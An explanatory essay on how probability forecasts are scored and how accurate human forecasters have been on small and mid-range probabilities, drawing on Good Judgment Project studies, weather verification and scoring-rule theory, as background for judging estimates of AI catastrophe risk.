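# Forecasting accuracy for rare and mid-range events, and what it implies for AI risk estimates

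## How probability forecasts are scored, and why rare events look easy

A probability forecast gives the probability that a specified event will happen by a specified date, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, a 4% chance that two named countries go to war this year, or a 0.1% chance of a large earthquake in one district this week. Weather services, intelligence analysts, epidemiologists, economists and gamblers all make such forecasts, with probabilities ranging from under 1% to over 99%. Researchers have checked forecasts in the middle of that range many times, but those at the bottom are harder to check because rare events produce few cases and the usual scores make errors there look tiny.

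A small probability here means a stated chance under 5%, and a very small one means a chance under 1%. The mid-range runs from about 20% to about 80%. An AI catastrophe is an event caused by artificial intelligence that kills at least 10% of humanity. Nobody can yet check estimates of its probability against outcomes, so how much to trust them depends partly on how accurate people's small probabilities have been on questions that have already resolved.

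Some researchers think skilled forecasters estimate small probabilities about as well as larger ones. Some think people usually state small probabilities too high, giving a several percent chance to events that almost never happen. Others think people usually state them too low, so that events given a 1% chance happen far more often than once in a hundred times. And some critics reject probability estimates for unprecedented risks, because they think a number not based on comparable past cases carries no real information.

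### What a probability for one event means

A single day cannot show that a 30% forecast of rain was right, because it will either rain or not. On the frequentist account, a probability describes a long series of trials and implies nothing about any one of them. The paper *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing* argues that this account depends on the single-case probabilities it rejects. A frequentist will say that a fair coin's probability of one half predicts nothing about the next toss, but does predict that the share of heads in 10,000 tosses will very probably fall between 48% and 52%. That run of 10,000 tosses is itself a single event, so anyone who relies on the prediction relies on a probability for a single case. A patient who weighs the risk of an operation does the same. On this argument, a probability describes someone's state of knowledge.

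*On Individual Risk* (2014) proposes starting from the individual probabilities and working outward, which leads to a practical test. The forecaster may announce any probability for any day, but to earn trust, the announced probabilities must bear some relation to what happened over all the days forecast. The test can therefore assess a record of forecasts but not a single forecast.

This also gives a practical meaning to phrases such as "the true chance is 1%". Among cases that look alike on the available information, the event happens in about one in a hundred. Two forecasters with different information can therefore give different probabilities for the same day and both be well calibrated. Someone who knows only the local climate may say 20% every day, while someone with radar says 5% on some days and 90% on others.

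### Tournaments, markets and elicitation

Researchers study probability forecasts from three main settings. In a forecasting tournament, contestants give probabilities for the same list of questions, each with a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer, and the organisers score them afterwards. Superforecasters are generalists, rather than subject experts, with top records in these tournaments. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract pays one dollar, a price of seven cents implies a chance of roughly 7%. In expert elicitation, researchers define an event, ask each participant for its probability and often for reasons, and may let participants revise their answers after seeing one another's arguments. The researchers may then pool the answers into one figure.

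Tournaments and markets need questions that resolve soon and interest forecasters, so most scored forecasts are on questions of that kind. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the prediction market Polymarket leans heavily towards cryptocurrency prices and sport, while Manifold, a rival, has many personal questions, such as whether a user will go to the gym that day. Probabilities for catastrophes decades away usually come from asking people for their estimates, which can't be scored because the outcomes aren't known yet.

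### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts are well calibrated if their probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 10% of events given a 10% chance occur. To check this, researchers sort a forecaster's answers into bins and compare the average stated probability in each bin with the share of events that occurred. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, did this for 85 rain forecasts by the US Weather Bureau. Rain fell 7% of the time when the stated chance was under 20%, but only half the time when it was 80% or more. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the probability scale.

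Overconfidence and underconfidence are easy to confuse when probabilities are near zero. Forecasts are overconfident when their probabilities are too close to 0 or 1, and underconfident when they are too close to the middle. A small probability that is too low is therefore overconfident, as when events given 1% happen 5% of the time. One that is too high is underconfident, as when events given 5% happen 1% of the time.

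Calibration alone is a weak standard. Someone who knows that it rains on a fifth of days can be well calibrated by forecasting a 20% chance of rain every morning. That forecaster lacks discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a papal conclave of 100 cardinals, with one question per cardinal. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred becomes pope. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Anyone with a stake in the outcome would prefer the second set of forecasts, even though they look worse calibrated, because one of the five front-runners became pope when the forecast implied one in ten, and none of the other 95 did.

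### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Write *f* for the stated probability and *o* for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is

(*f* − *o*)²

and a forecaster's result is the average over all questions. Lower is better. A score of 0 means complete certainty in the right direction every time, and 1 means complete certainty in the wrong one. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, and so runs from 0 to 2. Some tournaments still use that version, which is why published scores can differ by a factor of two.

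The logarithmic score, or log score, is

−ln *f* if the event happens, and −ln(1 − *f*) if it does not.

Lower is again better, and scores that use natural logarithms are measured in nats. If the event happens, a forecast of 50% scores 0.69, 1% scores 4.6, 0.1% scores 6.9, and 0% scores infinity.

Both scores have a property that statisticians call strict propriety: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating an honest belief, and by nothing else. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true chance is *p*, the expected score is

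*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

which is smallest when *f* equals *p*. For the log score, setting the derivative of the expected value to zero gives the same answer. Plausible alternatives fail this test, and they fail badly for rare events. Suppose a tournament charged the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring. A contestant who believed the chance was 5% would expect a loss of 0.05 by saying zero and 0.095 by saying 5%, so the best strategy would be to round every small probability down to nothing. Simple accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no calls, has a similar defect: anyone who answers "no" to a thousand questions about 1% events will be right about 990 times.

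The Brier formula also shows why rare events look easy. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the part of the score that a forecaster cannot reduce without better information, and it falls from 0.25 at 50% to 0.0099 at 1%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster therefore expects a score about 25 times lower on 1% events than on 50% events. Forecasting 0% for every 1% event is almost as good, with an expected score of 0.01. The minimum expected log score also falls for rare events, but less steeply, from 0.693 nats at 50% to 0.056 at 1%.

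A low average score on a set of unlikely events is therefore no evidence of skill. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations. Paleka and colleagues show that mixing question types can also mislead. For example, a set might contain 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the 50% questions gets an average Brier score of 0.125. Another forecaster, who knows only the base rate for the rare events but cuts the score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15, gets a better average of about 0.10.

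One can separate the pieces. Sort *N* questions into groups by stated probability. Group *k* has *n*ₖ questions, a stated probability *f*ₖ and an observed frequency *o*ₖ, and *ō* is the frequency over all the questions. The average Brier score then equals

Σ*n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²/*N* − Σ*n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *ō*)²/*N* + *ō*(1 − *ō*).

The first sum measures miscalibration, the sum subtracted from it measures discrimination, and the final term depends only on the questions. In the conclave example, the forecaster with the five front-runners scores 0.0005 − 0.0019 + 0.0099 = 0.0085, while the one who gives every cardinal 1% scores 0.0099. The first forecaster does better because the discrimination term is larger than the miscalibration term. The log score also ranks that forecaster first, at 0.032 nats against 0.056.

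A common correction is the skill score, which divides the improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would bring. If the reference forecast gives every cardinal 1%, the forecaster who picked front-runners has a skill score of 14%. This removes most of the effect of easy questions, though Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally not proper, even when the underlying score is. With the Brier skill score, the incentive to report something other than one's true probabilities fades as the number of independent questions grows.

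### What an error near zero costs

The floor is the same for everyone who answers a question, so the fair way to measure a mistake is by how much it raises the expected score above the floor. For the Brier score, the floor is *p*(1 − *p*) and the increase is (*f* − *p*)². For the log score, the increase is *p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

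Suppose a forecaster says 0.1% when the true probability is 1%. In 99 cases out of 100 the event does not happen, and the forecast's log score is 0.009 nats better than a forecast of 1% would get. In the other case the event happens, and the score is 2.3 nats worse. The expected penalty for the error is 0.014 nats under the log score and 0.000081 under the Brier score. For a forecaster who says 40% when the true probability is 50%, the expected penalties are 0.020 nats and 0.01. The two errors therefore have similar log penalties, but the Brier penalty is more than 120 times as large for the mid-range error.

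| True chance | Stated chance | Extra Brier score | Extra log score (nats) | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0.0001 | infinite | infinite |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.4 |

The last column uses odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*), and their logarithm, the log-odds. On the log-odds scale, 0.1% and 1% are far apart, while 40% and 50% are close together. The table also shows that the log score can be severe on forecasts that are too high as well as those that are too low, contrary to a common impression. When the true probability is 1%, a tenfold overstatement adds five times as much to the average penalty as a tenfold understatement. The overstatement adds a little on almost every question, while the understatement adds nothing until the event happens, and then adds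 a lot.

Under the Brier score, whenever an event's true chance is below one half, a forecast of zero gets a better expected score than any forecast above twice the true chance (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues 2021, *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*). If the true chance is one in ten, zero beats one in four, and if it is one in a thousand, zero beats one in 400. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, calls the zero forecast a disaster in the first case, because it rules out something that happens one time in ten, and recommends replacing the Brier score with one based on likelihood, which for yes-or-no events amounts to the log score. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues conclude more mildly that the choice of score should reflect the task.

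Every proper score amounts to a weighted average of the losses that forecast errors cause to decision makers who each act once the chance of an event passes some threshold, a result that Gneiting and Raftery review. For example, a homeowner who can pay $500 to avoid a possible loss of $100,000 should pay if the chance exceeds 0.5%. If the true chance is 1% and the forecast is 0.1%, this homeowner skips the protection and is worse off by $500 on average. Someone whose threshold is 5% does nothing under either number and loses nothing by the error. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so those between 0.1% and 1% contribute very little to it. The log score weights a threshold *q* by 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is about fifty times larger at 0.5% than at 50%. The log score is therefore a closer match for people who make decisions about insurance, reactor safety or pandemics, because their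 thresholds are very low. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses an argument about incentives to reach the same advice, recommending the log score when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters.

However, a single surprise can outweigh hundreds of ordinary questions in the log score. Serafini and colleagues mention this sensitivity as a known weakness of likelihood-based comparisons in earthquake research. Errors in the recorded answers make the problem worse. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for one set of questions that software resolved by searching the web, and they also list disputed resolutions on Polymarket. If 1% of answers flip at random, an event with a true chance of 0.1% will be recorded as a "yes" about 1.1% of the time, so a forecaster does best by saying 1.1%. With answers that noisy, no score can reward a forecaster for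 correctly saying 0.1% instead of 1%. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of many unrelated events, and a critic suspects that the real rate is far lower. To reject the 1% rate at the usual 5% level, the critic needs a long run of questions in which no event occurs. If the real rate is 1%, the chance of no events in *n* questions is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 299. For a stated 0.1%, the critic needs about 3,000 questions. The number needed is approximately three divided by the stated probability.

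Showing that a forecaster's small probabilities are too low is quicker than showing that they are too high. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 299 events a 0.1% chance. If the forecasts are right, two or more of the events will happen less than 4% of the time. If the true chance is 1%, two or more will happen about 80% of the time. A modest record can therefore reveal that very small probabilities are ten times too low, while showing that 1% is too high takes hundreds of questions on which the event doesn't happen. A short record in which none of the events happen is consistent with probabilities that are too high or too low.

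Few data sets are nearly this large. A tournament typically has about 100 questions, and only some of them concern unlikely events. If ten questions per tournament sit at 1%, the critic needs thirty tournaments. More contestants do not help, because each question has only one outcome however many people answer it. More questions do not help either if their outcomes are strongly correlated. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system that, in September 2024, forecasts the politics of 2025. Nearly every answer depends on who wins the presidential election, so a system that treats one winner as certain has an even chance of an excellent score. Its record contains far fewer independent tests than questions.

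Even when most events are neither rare nor near-certain, a tournament of 100 questions can fail to identify the best forecasters. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, the Berkeley statistician Aldous (2021) simulated a tournament with 100 questions, whose true chances ran from 5% to 95%, and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. In one-on-one comparisons, a contestant whose typical error was five points smaller scored better about three times in four. Yet the most likely winner of the whole tournament ranked around 100th in true accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won. These contestants gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same scores, while a few of the many less accurate contestants happened to err in the direction that events took. The effect weakened when Aldous assumed that even the best contestants made sizeable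 errors, and the model treats people's errors as independent, which Aldous concedes is unrealistic. The result is still a good reason to want evidence from several tournaments before calling anyone skilled.

Timing also introduces a bias. Many questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date, and these can resolve "yes" as soon as the event happens but "no" only at the deadline. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) simulates a forecaster who knows every probability exactly and finds that the forecasts look too low if they are checked before all the deadlines have passed. For example, suppose 500 events each have a 1% chance of happening within five years and another 500 each have a 1% chance of happening within ten, with the chance spread evenly over time. After five years, the shorter questions are expected to have resolved "yes" five times and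 "no" 495 times. The longer ones are expected to have resolved "yes" two or three times, and none can have resolved "no" yet. About 1.5% of the resolved questions are then "yes", so a perfect forecaster who said 1% appears to have understated the risk by a third.

Simulations can get around this shortage because they can be run many times. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused simulated cities, strategy games and epidemics, described each situation to AI models in a written report, and asked for forecasts. In the city and strategy simulations, they then replayed the future 1,000 times from each pause to get a close estimate of every event's true chance. They used these estimates to measure each forecast's error, with the Brier formula for events between 5% and 95% and the log formula for rarer ones. In the city simulation, all 24 models overestimated the rare events.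 Their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, while the events' average true chance was 1.5%. Part of that gap comes from the study's design, because the replays started from the full state of the simulation while the models saw only a report. Even a sound forecast based on the report would be somewhat too high on questions chosen for their low true chance. But a simple base rate from the other cities had the same disadvantage and still beat eight of the models.

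### The forecaster's dilemma

Outside research, people rarely score a forecaster's whole record. They look at a disaster and ask who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) collects headlines of this kind, from admiring profiles of economists who had predicted the 2008 financial crisis to complaints about weather services after storms. The harshest case followed the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The scientists won their appeal, and Italy's supreme court confirmed their acquittal in 2015. Serafini and colleagues use 0.1% as a realistic figure for the chance of a strong earthquake near the town in the days before it struck, so a forecast of 0.1% could have been correct and still have looked like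 a mistake afterwards.

To illustrate the dilemma, suppose 1,000 events each have a true chance of 1%, and ten of them happen. An honest forecaster said 1% every time, and an alarmist said 50%. Over all 1,000 questions, the honest forecaster has an average loss of 0.056 nats and the alarmist 0.693, where lower is better. If a newspaper examines only the ten events that happened, the honest forecaster's average loss rises to 4.6 nats, while the alarmist's stays at 0.693. A forecaster judged only on disasters does best by always predicting disaster. Reviewing only quiet years has the opposite effect and favors complacent forecasters.

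Lerch and colleagues show that judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes is also misleading when the forecasts are of quantities. They drew random numbers around a centre that itself varied, and compared three forecasts. The perfect forecast used the centre, the second used only the long-run average, and the "extremist" added a large constant to the perfect forecast. Over all cases, their mean squared errors were 0.67, 0.99 and 6.96 respectively. On the largest 5% of outcomes alone, the errors were 2.12, 4.30 and 1.61, so the extremist did best. The reversal disappears when the outcome is highly predictable, because good forecasts then anticipate the extreme cases, but the disasters people care about are seldom that predictable.

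The remedy is to choose which cases to examine by something known beforehand. It is sound to collect every event that a forecaster put under 5% and count how many happened, but not to start from the events that happened and look up what the forecaster had said. For forecasts of quantities, weighted scores can also emphasize extreme values while remaining proper, and under these Lerch and colleagues' perfect forecast again ranked first. In their simulations, though, the weighting did not add statistical power, and a test based on the ordinary log score was often better at telling a good forecast from a bad one, even when the interest was in the extremes.

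### Tail calibration

A forecaster can be well calibrated overall but badly wrong about very rare events. For these events, error should be judged by the ratio between the stated probability and the observed frequency, but a reliability chart, which plots one against the other, shows the difference. If events given a 0.1% chance happen 1% of the time, the forecaster is wrong by a factor of ten, yet the gap on the chart is only 0.9 percentage points, too small to see.

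*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) uses ratios to define tail calibration for forecasts of quantities such as rainfall, and the definition applies equally to the death toll of a disaster. The occurrence ratio is how often the outcome exceeds a high threshold, divided by how often the forecasts predicted it would. This ratio should approach one as the threshold rises. The severity check takes only the cases above the threshold and tests whether the outcomes exceed it by as much as the forecasts implied. Looking at these cases does not bring back the forecaster's dilemma, because the severity check is always paired with the occurrence check, which an alarmist fails.

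Neither half implies the other. A forecaster may describe the sizes of disasters above the threshold perfectly, yet expect ten times too many of them. Another may get the number of disasters right on average but their sizes wrong, because the forecasts don't depend on the conditions that make a particular disaster large. Allen and colleagues prove that the standard notions of calibration do not in general guarantee tail calibration. They also extend an earlier theorem that no proper score can reliably separate the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. This is because altering a forecast only at sufficiently extreme values can change its tail completely while changing its expected score arbitrarily little.

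Tail calibration is the right property to check in a forecaster, but checking it still requires extreme cases. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) tests methods that correct a forecast's tail using past outcomes above the threshold. With very few such outcomes, a correction could improve the calibration of severity and still make predictions of the upper tail worse. The paper's safeguard stays closer to the uncorrected forecast when cases are scarce. It gives the correction half its weight at 50 cases, a figure chosen for the stress test, not as a general rule. There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate such a correction.

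## The case that skilled forecasters handle small probabilities well

The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and their colleagues argue that practised forecasters make real distinctions across the whole probability scale, including near its ends. On their view, a good forecaster who moves from 5% to 2% has usually learned something, and replacing both numbers with "unlikely" loses that information. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019), Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues conclude that superforecasters should have the "loudest voices" when information is ambiguous or the consequences are dire.

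The evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, one of five university teams that competed in forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the tournaments and wrote the questions, which concerned elections, wars, treaties and economies. The project recruited thousands of volunteers, gave some of them an hour of training in probability and put some into online teams. At the end of each year it moved the top 2% into elite teams as superforecasters. After two years its lead was so large that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams. Mellers et al. (2014) found that training, teamwork and grouping top performers together improved both calibration and discrimination. The superforecasters kept their lead in later years, whereas they would have slipped back towards the average if they had just been lucky. Mellers and colleagues report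 that the project's methods made amateurs 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts, even when the analysts had access to classified information.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Intelligence analysts usually describe chances in words, and many defend this by arguing that world politics is too complex for numbers to mean much. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this argument by making the project's forecasts vaguer and checking whether accuracy fell. If the difference between forecasts of 5% and 12% were noise, rounding them would not reduce accuracy, and it could even make overconfident forecasters more accurate.

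The researchers used 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, from 1,832 people who had each made at least 25 forecasts in a tournament year. They divided the probability scale into bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. Two bins turn every forecast into 25% or 75%, and correspond to phrases such as "we judge", which convey only that a statement is probably true. Three bins correspond to low, medium and high confidence. Seven equal bins turn every forecast below about 14% into 7%. The last scheme used the seven phrases that the US Director of National Intelligence recommended in 2015, whose bins are narrow at the ends. "Remote" covers only 1% to 5%, and the researchers put forecasts of 0% there too. Because forecasts on the same question are not independent, they averaged each group's Brier scores on each question and compared the averages before and after rounding.

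Rounding forecasts into two bins made the average score across all forecasters 31% worse. Three bins made it 12% worse, seven equal bins 1.9% worse and the official phrases 0.7% worse. Superforecasters started from much better scores, averaging 0.093 against 0.189 for people who worked alone without training, and their scores worsened by far larger percentages: 562%, 236%, 40% and 6%. Questions on which the original score was almost zero raise these averages a lot. For example, a superforecaster who says 2% about something that does not happen scores 0.0004. With two bins the forecast becomes 25% and the score 0.0625, more than 150 times as large. The median losses for superforecasters are smaller, at 142%, 55%, 10% and 1.7%. Their median score is 0.032, so the 10% loss with seven bins is only about 0.003.

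### Where precision paid most

Friedman commented on an earlier version of this work in *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, an article from the Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities. "Forecasters achieved their highest returns to precision when describing very small probabilities," Friedman said, giving the difference between 5% and 2% as an example. The published paper supports this for superforecasters but not for forecasters in general. The table shows the median change in score when Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts into seven equal bins. A positive figure means rounding made the score worse.

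| Original forecast | All forecasters, Brier | All forecasters, log | Superforecasters, Brier | Superforecasters, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14% or 86–100% | −0.5% | −7.5% | 32.2% | 55.0% |
| 15–28% or 72–85% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 12.1% | 9.4% |
| 29–42% or 57–71% | 2.2% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| 43–56% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

Among superforecasters, the loss from rounding grows steadily towards the ends of the scale under both the Brier and log scores. In the end bins, the mean loss is larger than the median under both scores, at 86% for Brier and 70% for log, though the log figure is not statistically significant. For all forecasters together, rounding the most extreme forecasts improved the typical score, so most people's extreme forecasts were evidently too extreme. The improvement is larger under the log score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Rounding these forecasts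 worsened the mean Brier score by 3.4%, less than the 4.3% loss in the neighbouring bins.

Each row of the table combines the two ends of the scale because a 3% forecast that a president will lose office is also a 97% forecast that the president will stay in office. This makes sense for measuring precision, but it can hide a bias. If events given 3% happened 1% of the time, and events given 97% happened 95% of the time, the two errors would cancel and the forecasts would look well calibrated.

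### What a rounding loss can show

The large losses at the ends do not all come from fine distinctions, as a short calculation makes clear. Take a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts within one bin average *f̄*. Replacing them all with the midpoint *m* raises the expected Brier score by

variance of the forecasts + (*f̄* − *m*)².

The variance measures how much the forecaster's distinctions within the bin improve the expected score. The squared term depends only on how far the bin's midpoint is from the forecaster's average. A forecaster who correctly gives every unlikely event a 1% chance makes no distinctions, yet rounding those forecasts to about 7% worsens the expected score by 38%, from 0.0099 to about 0.0137. A forecaster who correctly gives half of the events a 1% chance and the other half 5% does make a distinction, but replacing both numbers with 3% worsens the expected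 score by only 1.4%.

The superforecasters' losses from rounding in the bottom bin are therefore best read as evidence about whether their low forecasts were at roughly the right level. Rounding a 1% forecast to 7% worsens the expected Brier score only if such events happen less than about 4% of the time, or about 3% for the log score. If the superforecasters' 1% events had happened 5% of the time, rounding would have improved their scores, as it did for the typical forecaster. Their losses therefore count against the suspicion that their small probabilities were many times too low, at least on these questions. But rounding would have hurt their scores whether the true rate was 0.2% or 2%.

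Friedman and colleagues also tried rounding to the average forecast in each bin instead of the midpoint, which removes much of the squared term, and report that their findings held. The official phrases provide another check because they let superforecasters express a probability close to 3%. With that option, the superforecasters' median loss fell from 10% to 1.7%, so finer distinctions added little to their scores. However, such distinctions would improve a Brier score only slightly even if they were sound.

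The researchers also estimated how many bins each person could use reliably, by finding the smallest number at which rounding no longer reduced accuracy by a statistically detectable amount. Superforecasters averaged 11.3 bins, and a typical forecaster outside that group had between three and four. Training and the number of questions a person answered predicted the number of bins, while education and numeracy did not. Friedman and colleagues note, however, that more answers also make small rounding losses easier to detect. Mellers and colleagues cite a separate test in which rounding to the nearest 10% made superforecasters less accurate, and infer that they can draw at least 12 distinctions. That is far more than most critics of numerical forecasts would grant, but a scale with 11 or 12 equal steps has a bottom step about nine percentage points wide, which would include forecasts of 1%,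 3% and 8%.

People who give more precise probabilities also tend to be more accurate. In *Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, a review of the book, Collins reports that forecasters who answer in single percentage points beat those who answer in fives, who beat those who answer in tens. That pattern alone is weak evidence, because diligent people may both choose exact numbers and do more research. The rounding test is better because it compares each group's forecasts with rounded versions of the same forecasts.

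### Three years of confidence and accuracy

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) also measured calibration directly in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, using 494,552 of the project's forecasts, made by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. They compared the probability each forecaster gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often such outcomes occurred. Forecasters were 65.4% confident on average and right 63.3% of the time, making them overconfident by 2.1 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 3%). Moore and colleagues cite an average gap of 9 points in earlier research and 12 points among the political experts in an earlier study by Tetlock.

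Training and teamwork further reduced overconfidence. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 points, and trained people working in teams by 0.7. Confidence and accuracy also rose together as forecasters learned more. Average confidence was 59.0% and accuracy 57.0% in the first month of the tournament, compared with 76.4% and 76.1% in the last month of the third year.

The forecasters were more overconfident at the top of the scale than these averages suggest. When they put the probability at 95%, they were right 90% of the time, and when they were certain, they were right only 84% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, giving one answer 95% means giving the other 5%, so outcomes they gave a 5% chance happened about 10% of the time, and outcomes they treated as impossible happened about 16% of the time. Forecasts made with certainty were 7.8% of the total. If every forecast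 counts equally, they account for about 1.2 of the 2.1 points of overconfidence.

The worst of these forecasts came soon after a question opened, when forecasters had the least information. Moore and colleagues compare these forecasters to a baseball batter who risks striking out in the hope of a home run. The leaderboards may have encouraged this. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts on average, but a contestant who wants to finish first can gain from a bold forecast.

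This explains why rounding helped the typical forecaster at the ends of the scale. If events that people give a 0% chance happen 16% of the time, raising the forecast from 0% to 7% cuts the expected Brier score from 0.16 to about 0.14. Moore and colleagues left out the superforecasters of the second and third years, so their result applies to educated and motivated volunteers, not to the best forecasters. The view that skilled people handle small probabilities well therefore depends on defining "skilled" strictly, because ordinary participants in the same tournament, answering the same kind of question, set their smallest probabilities too low.

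### Weather forecasters and fast feedback

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration, meaning that their probabilities match how often events occur. The record that Brier checked in 1950 was not impressive, but results were much better after the National Weather Service began adding rain probabilities to its public forecasts across the United States in 1965. Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) reviewed operational and experimental programmes and concluded that forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and for daily high and low temperatures. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts*, a later analysis of the service's rain forecasts, also found good calibration but somewhat weak discrimination, or ability to separate wet days from dry ones.

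Meteorologists are unusually well placed to learn what a small probability means, because they find out the next day whether it rained. A forecaster who gives a 2% chance of rain on 60 days a year will have 300 such days in five years, and it should rain on about six of them. If it rains on 20, the forecaster can tell that 2% was too low. The average volunteer in Moore and colleagues' data answered only 65 questions in all, and probably gave 2% on few of them.

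Moore and colleagues rate their volunteers as comparable to Murphy and Winkler's meteorologists. The meteorologists' average Brier score for next-day rain was 0.13, while the volunteers scored 0.14 in the final week of each question and 0.10 on the final day. The comparison is loose because the two groups forecast different events. Moore and colleagues suspect that prompt feedback helped their forecasters, as it helps meteorologists, but their data do not show this. Forecasters with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one, and calibration was good from the start.

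Rain is also a common event. The meteorologists' record shows that people can learn to use low probabilities for everyday events, but it isn't evidence of how well they would estimate the chance of a flood that comes once in 500 years. No forecaster lives long enough to get feedback on such estimates.

### How far down the scale the evidence reaches

IARPA aimed for questions about events with a chance between 10% and 90% and rejected those outside that range as too easy. Small probabilities entered the record mostly because forecasts moved toward 0% or 100% after a question opened. The probability that a dictator will fall by December may start at 20% and drop to 1% in the last week simply because little time remains. Friedman and colleagues call a forecast a "lay-up" if it is at most 5% or at least 95% and is made within two weeks of the closing date. They counted 109,240 of these, an eighth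 of their data. The average forecast was made 76 days before the question closed. Judging that a government will survive three more days is a different task from judging that a new kind of disaster will not happen for decades.

Most of the questions also resolve "no". *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) uses predictions by 44 superforecasters in the tournament's second year about 123 events, of which 23 occurred. A forecaster who generally doubted that anything would change would do well on such a list. The list also contains few surprises, which makes low forecasts hard to check. If a superforecaster had put 60 of those events at 1% and none had happened, that would be only weak evidence that the true rate was 0.1% rather than 1%.

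The answer scale sets another limit. The finest scale that Friedman and colleagues consider is whole percentages from 0 to 100, so its lowest value above zero is 1%. About half of the forecasts were multiples of 10%, and another quarter were other multiples of 5%. Some 19% were exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers had to change these to 1% and 99% for the log score, which becomes infinite if a forecast of 0% turns out wrong. As a result, the part of the analysis best suited to very small probabilities treated a forecaster who meant one in ten thousand the same as one who meant one in a hundred.

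The evidence for this view therefore weakens as the probabilities get smaller. Superforecasters draw informative distinctions down to about 10%, on hundreds of questions and under both scores. Between 1% and 10%, their forecasts seem roughly right, but a rounding test cannot distinguish an accurate 1% forecast from one made when the true probability is 2% or 0.2%. Below 1%, the tournaments provide almost no evidence, because the 380 questions would be too few to check a 0.1% forecast even if all of them had concerned rare events.

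Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), who hold this view, acknowledge its limits in *False Dichotomy Alert*, a reply to critics of the superforecasting research. They say the programme aimed to help analysts with questions that resolve quickly, not to estimate the chance of extreme disasters. They see sound statistical reasons to expect that the power of their methods "will fall toward zero for increasingly rare events". They add that nobody has tested whether selecting and training superforecasters produces people who can handle such risks, and that neither they nor their critics know at what point the gains disappear.

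Their rough figures for discrimination illustrate the difficulty. A superforecaster who raises the alarm often enough to catch half of the events that happen will also raise it for about 16% of those that do not, compared with about 31% for an ordinary forecaster who catches half. If half of all the events happen, 76% of the superforecaster's alarms are correct, against 62% of the ordinary forecaster's. If only 1% happen, the figures are 3.1% and 1.6%. The superforecaster's alarms are then about twice as likely to be correct, but nearly all of them are false. The calculation also assumes that skill on difficult mid-range questions carries over in full to rare ones.

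Tetlock and colleagues nevertheless want better judgments of rare risks, because governments can't prepare for every catastrophe and must decide which are likely enough to justify the cost. A government that refuses to give a probability still makes that judgment, only less openly. They ask what a prudent US president would have done if briefings in the autumn of 2019 had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%, and whether the president would have been more willing to act if the briefers had a proven record. The example is fair, since a tournament can show whether events a forecaster puts at 10% happen more often than those the forecaster puts at 1%. A change from 0.01% to 0.1% might matter as much for a deadlier threat, but no tournament has tested whether anyone can detect it.

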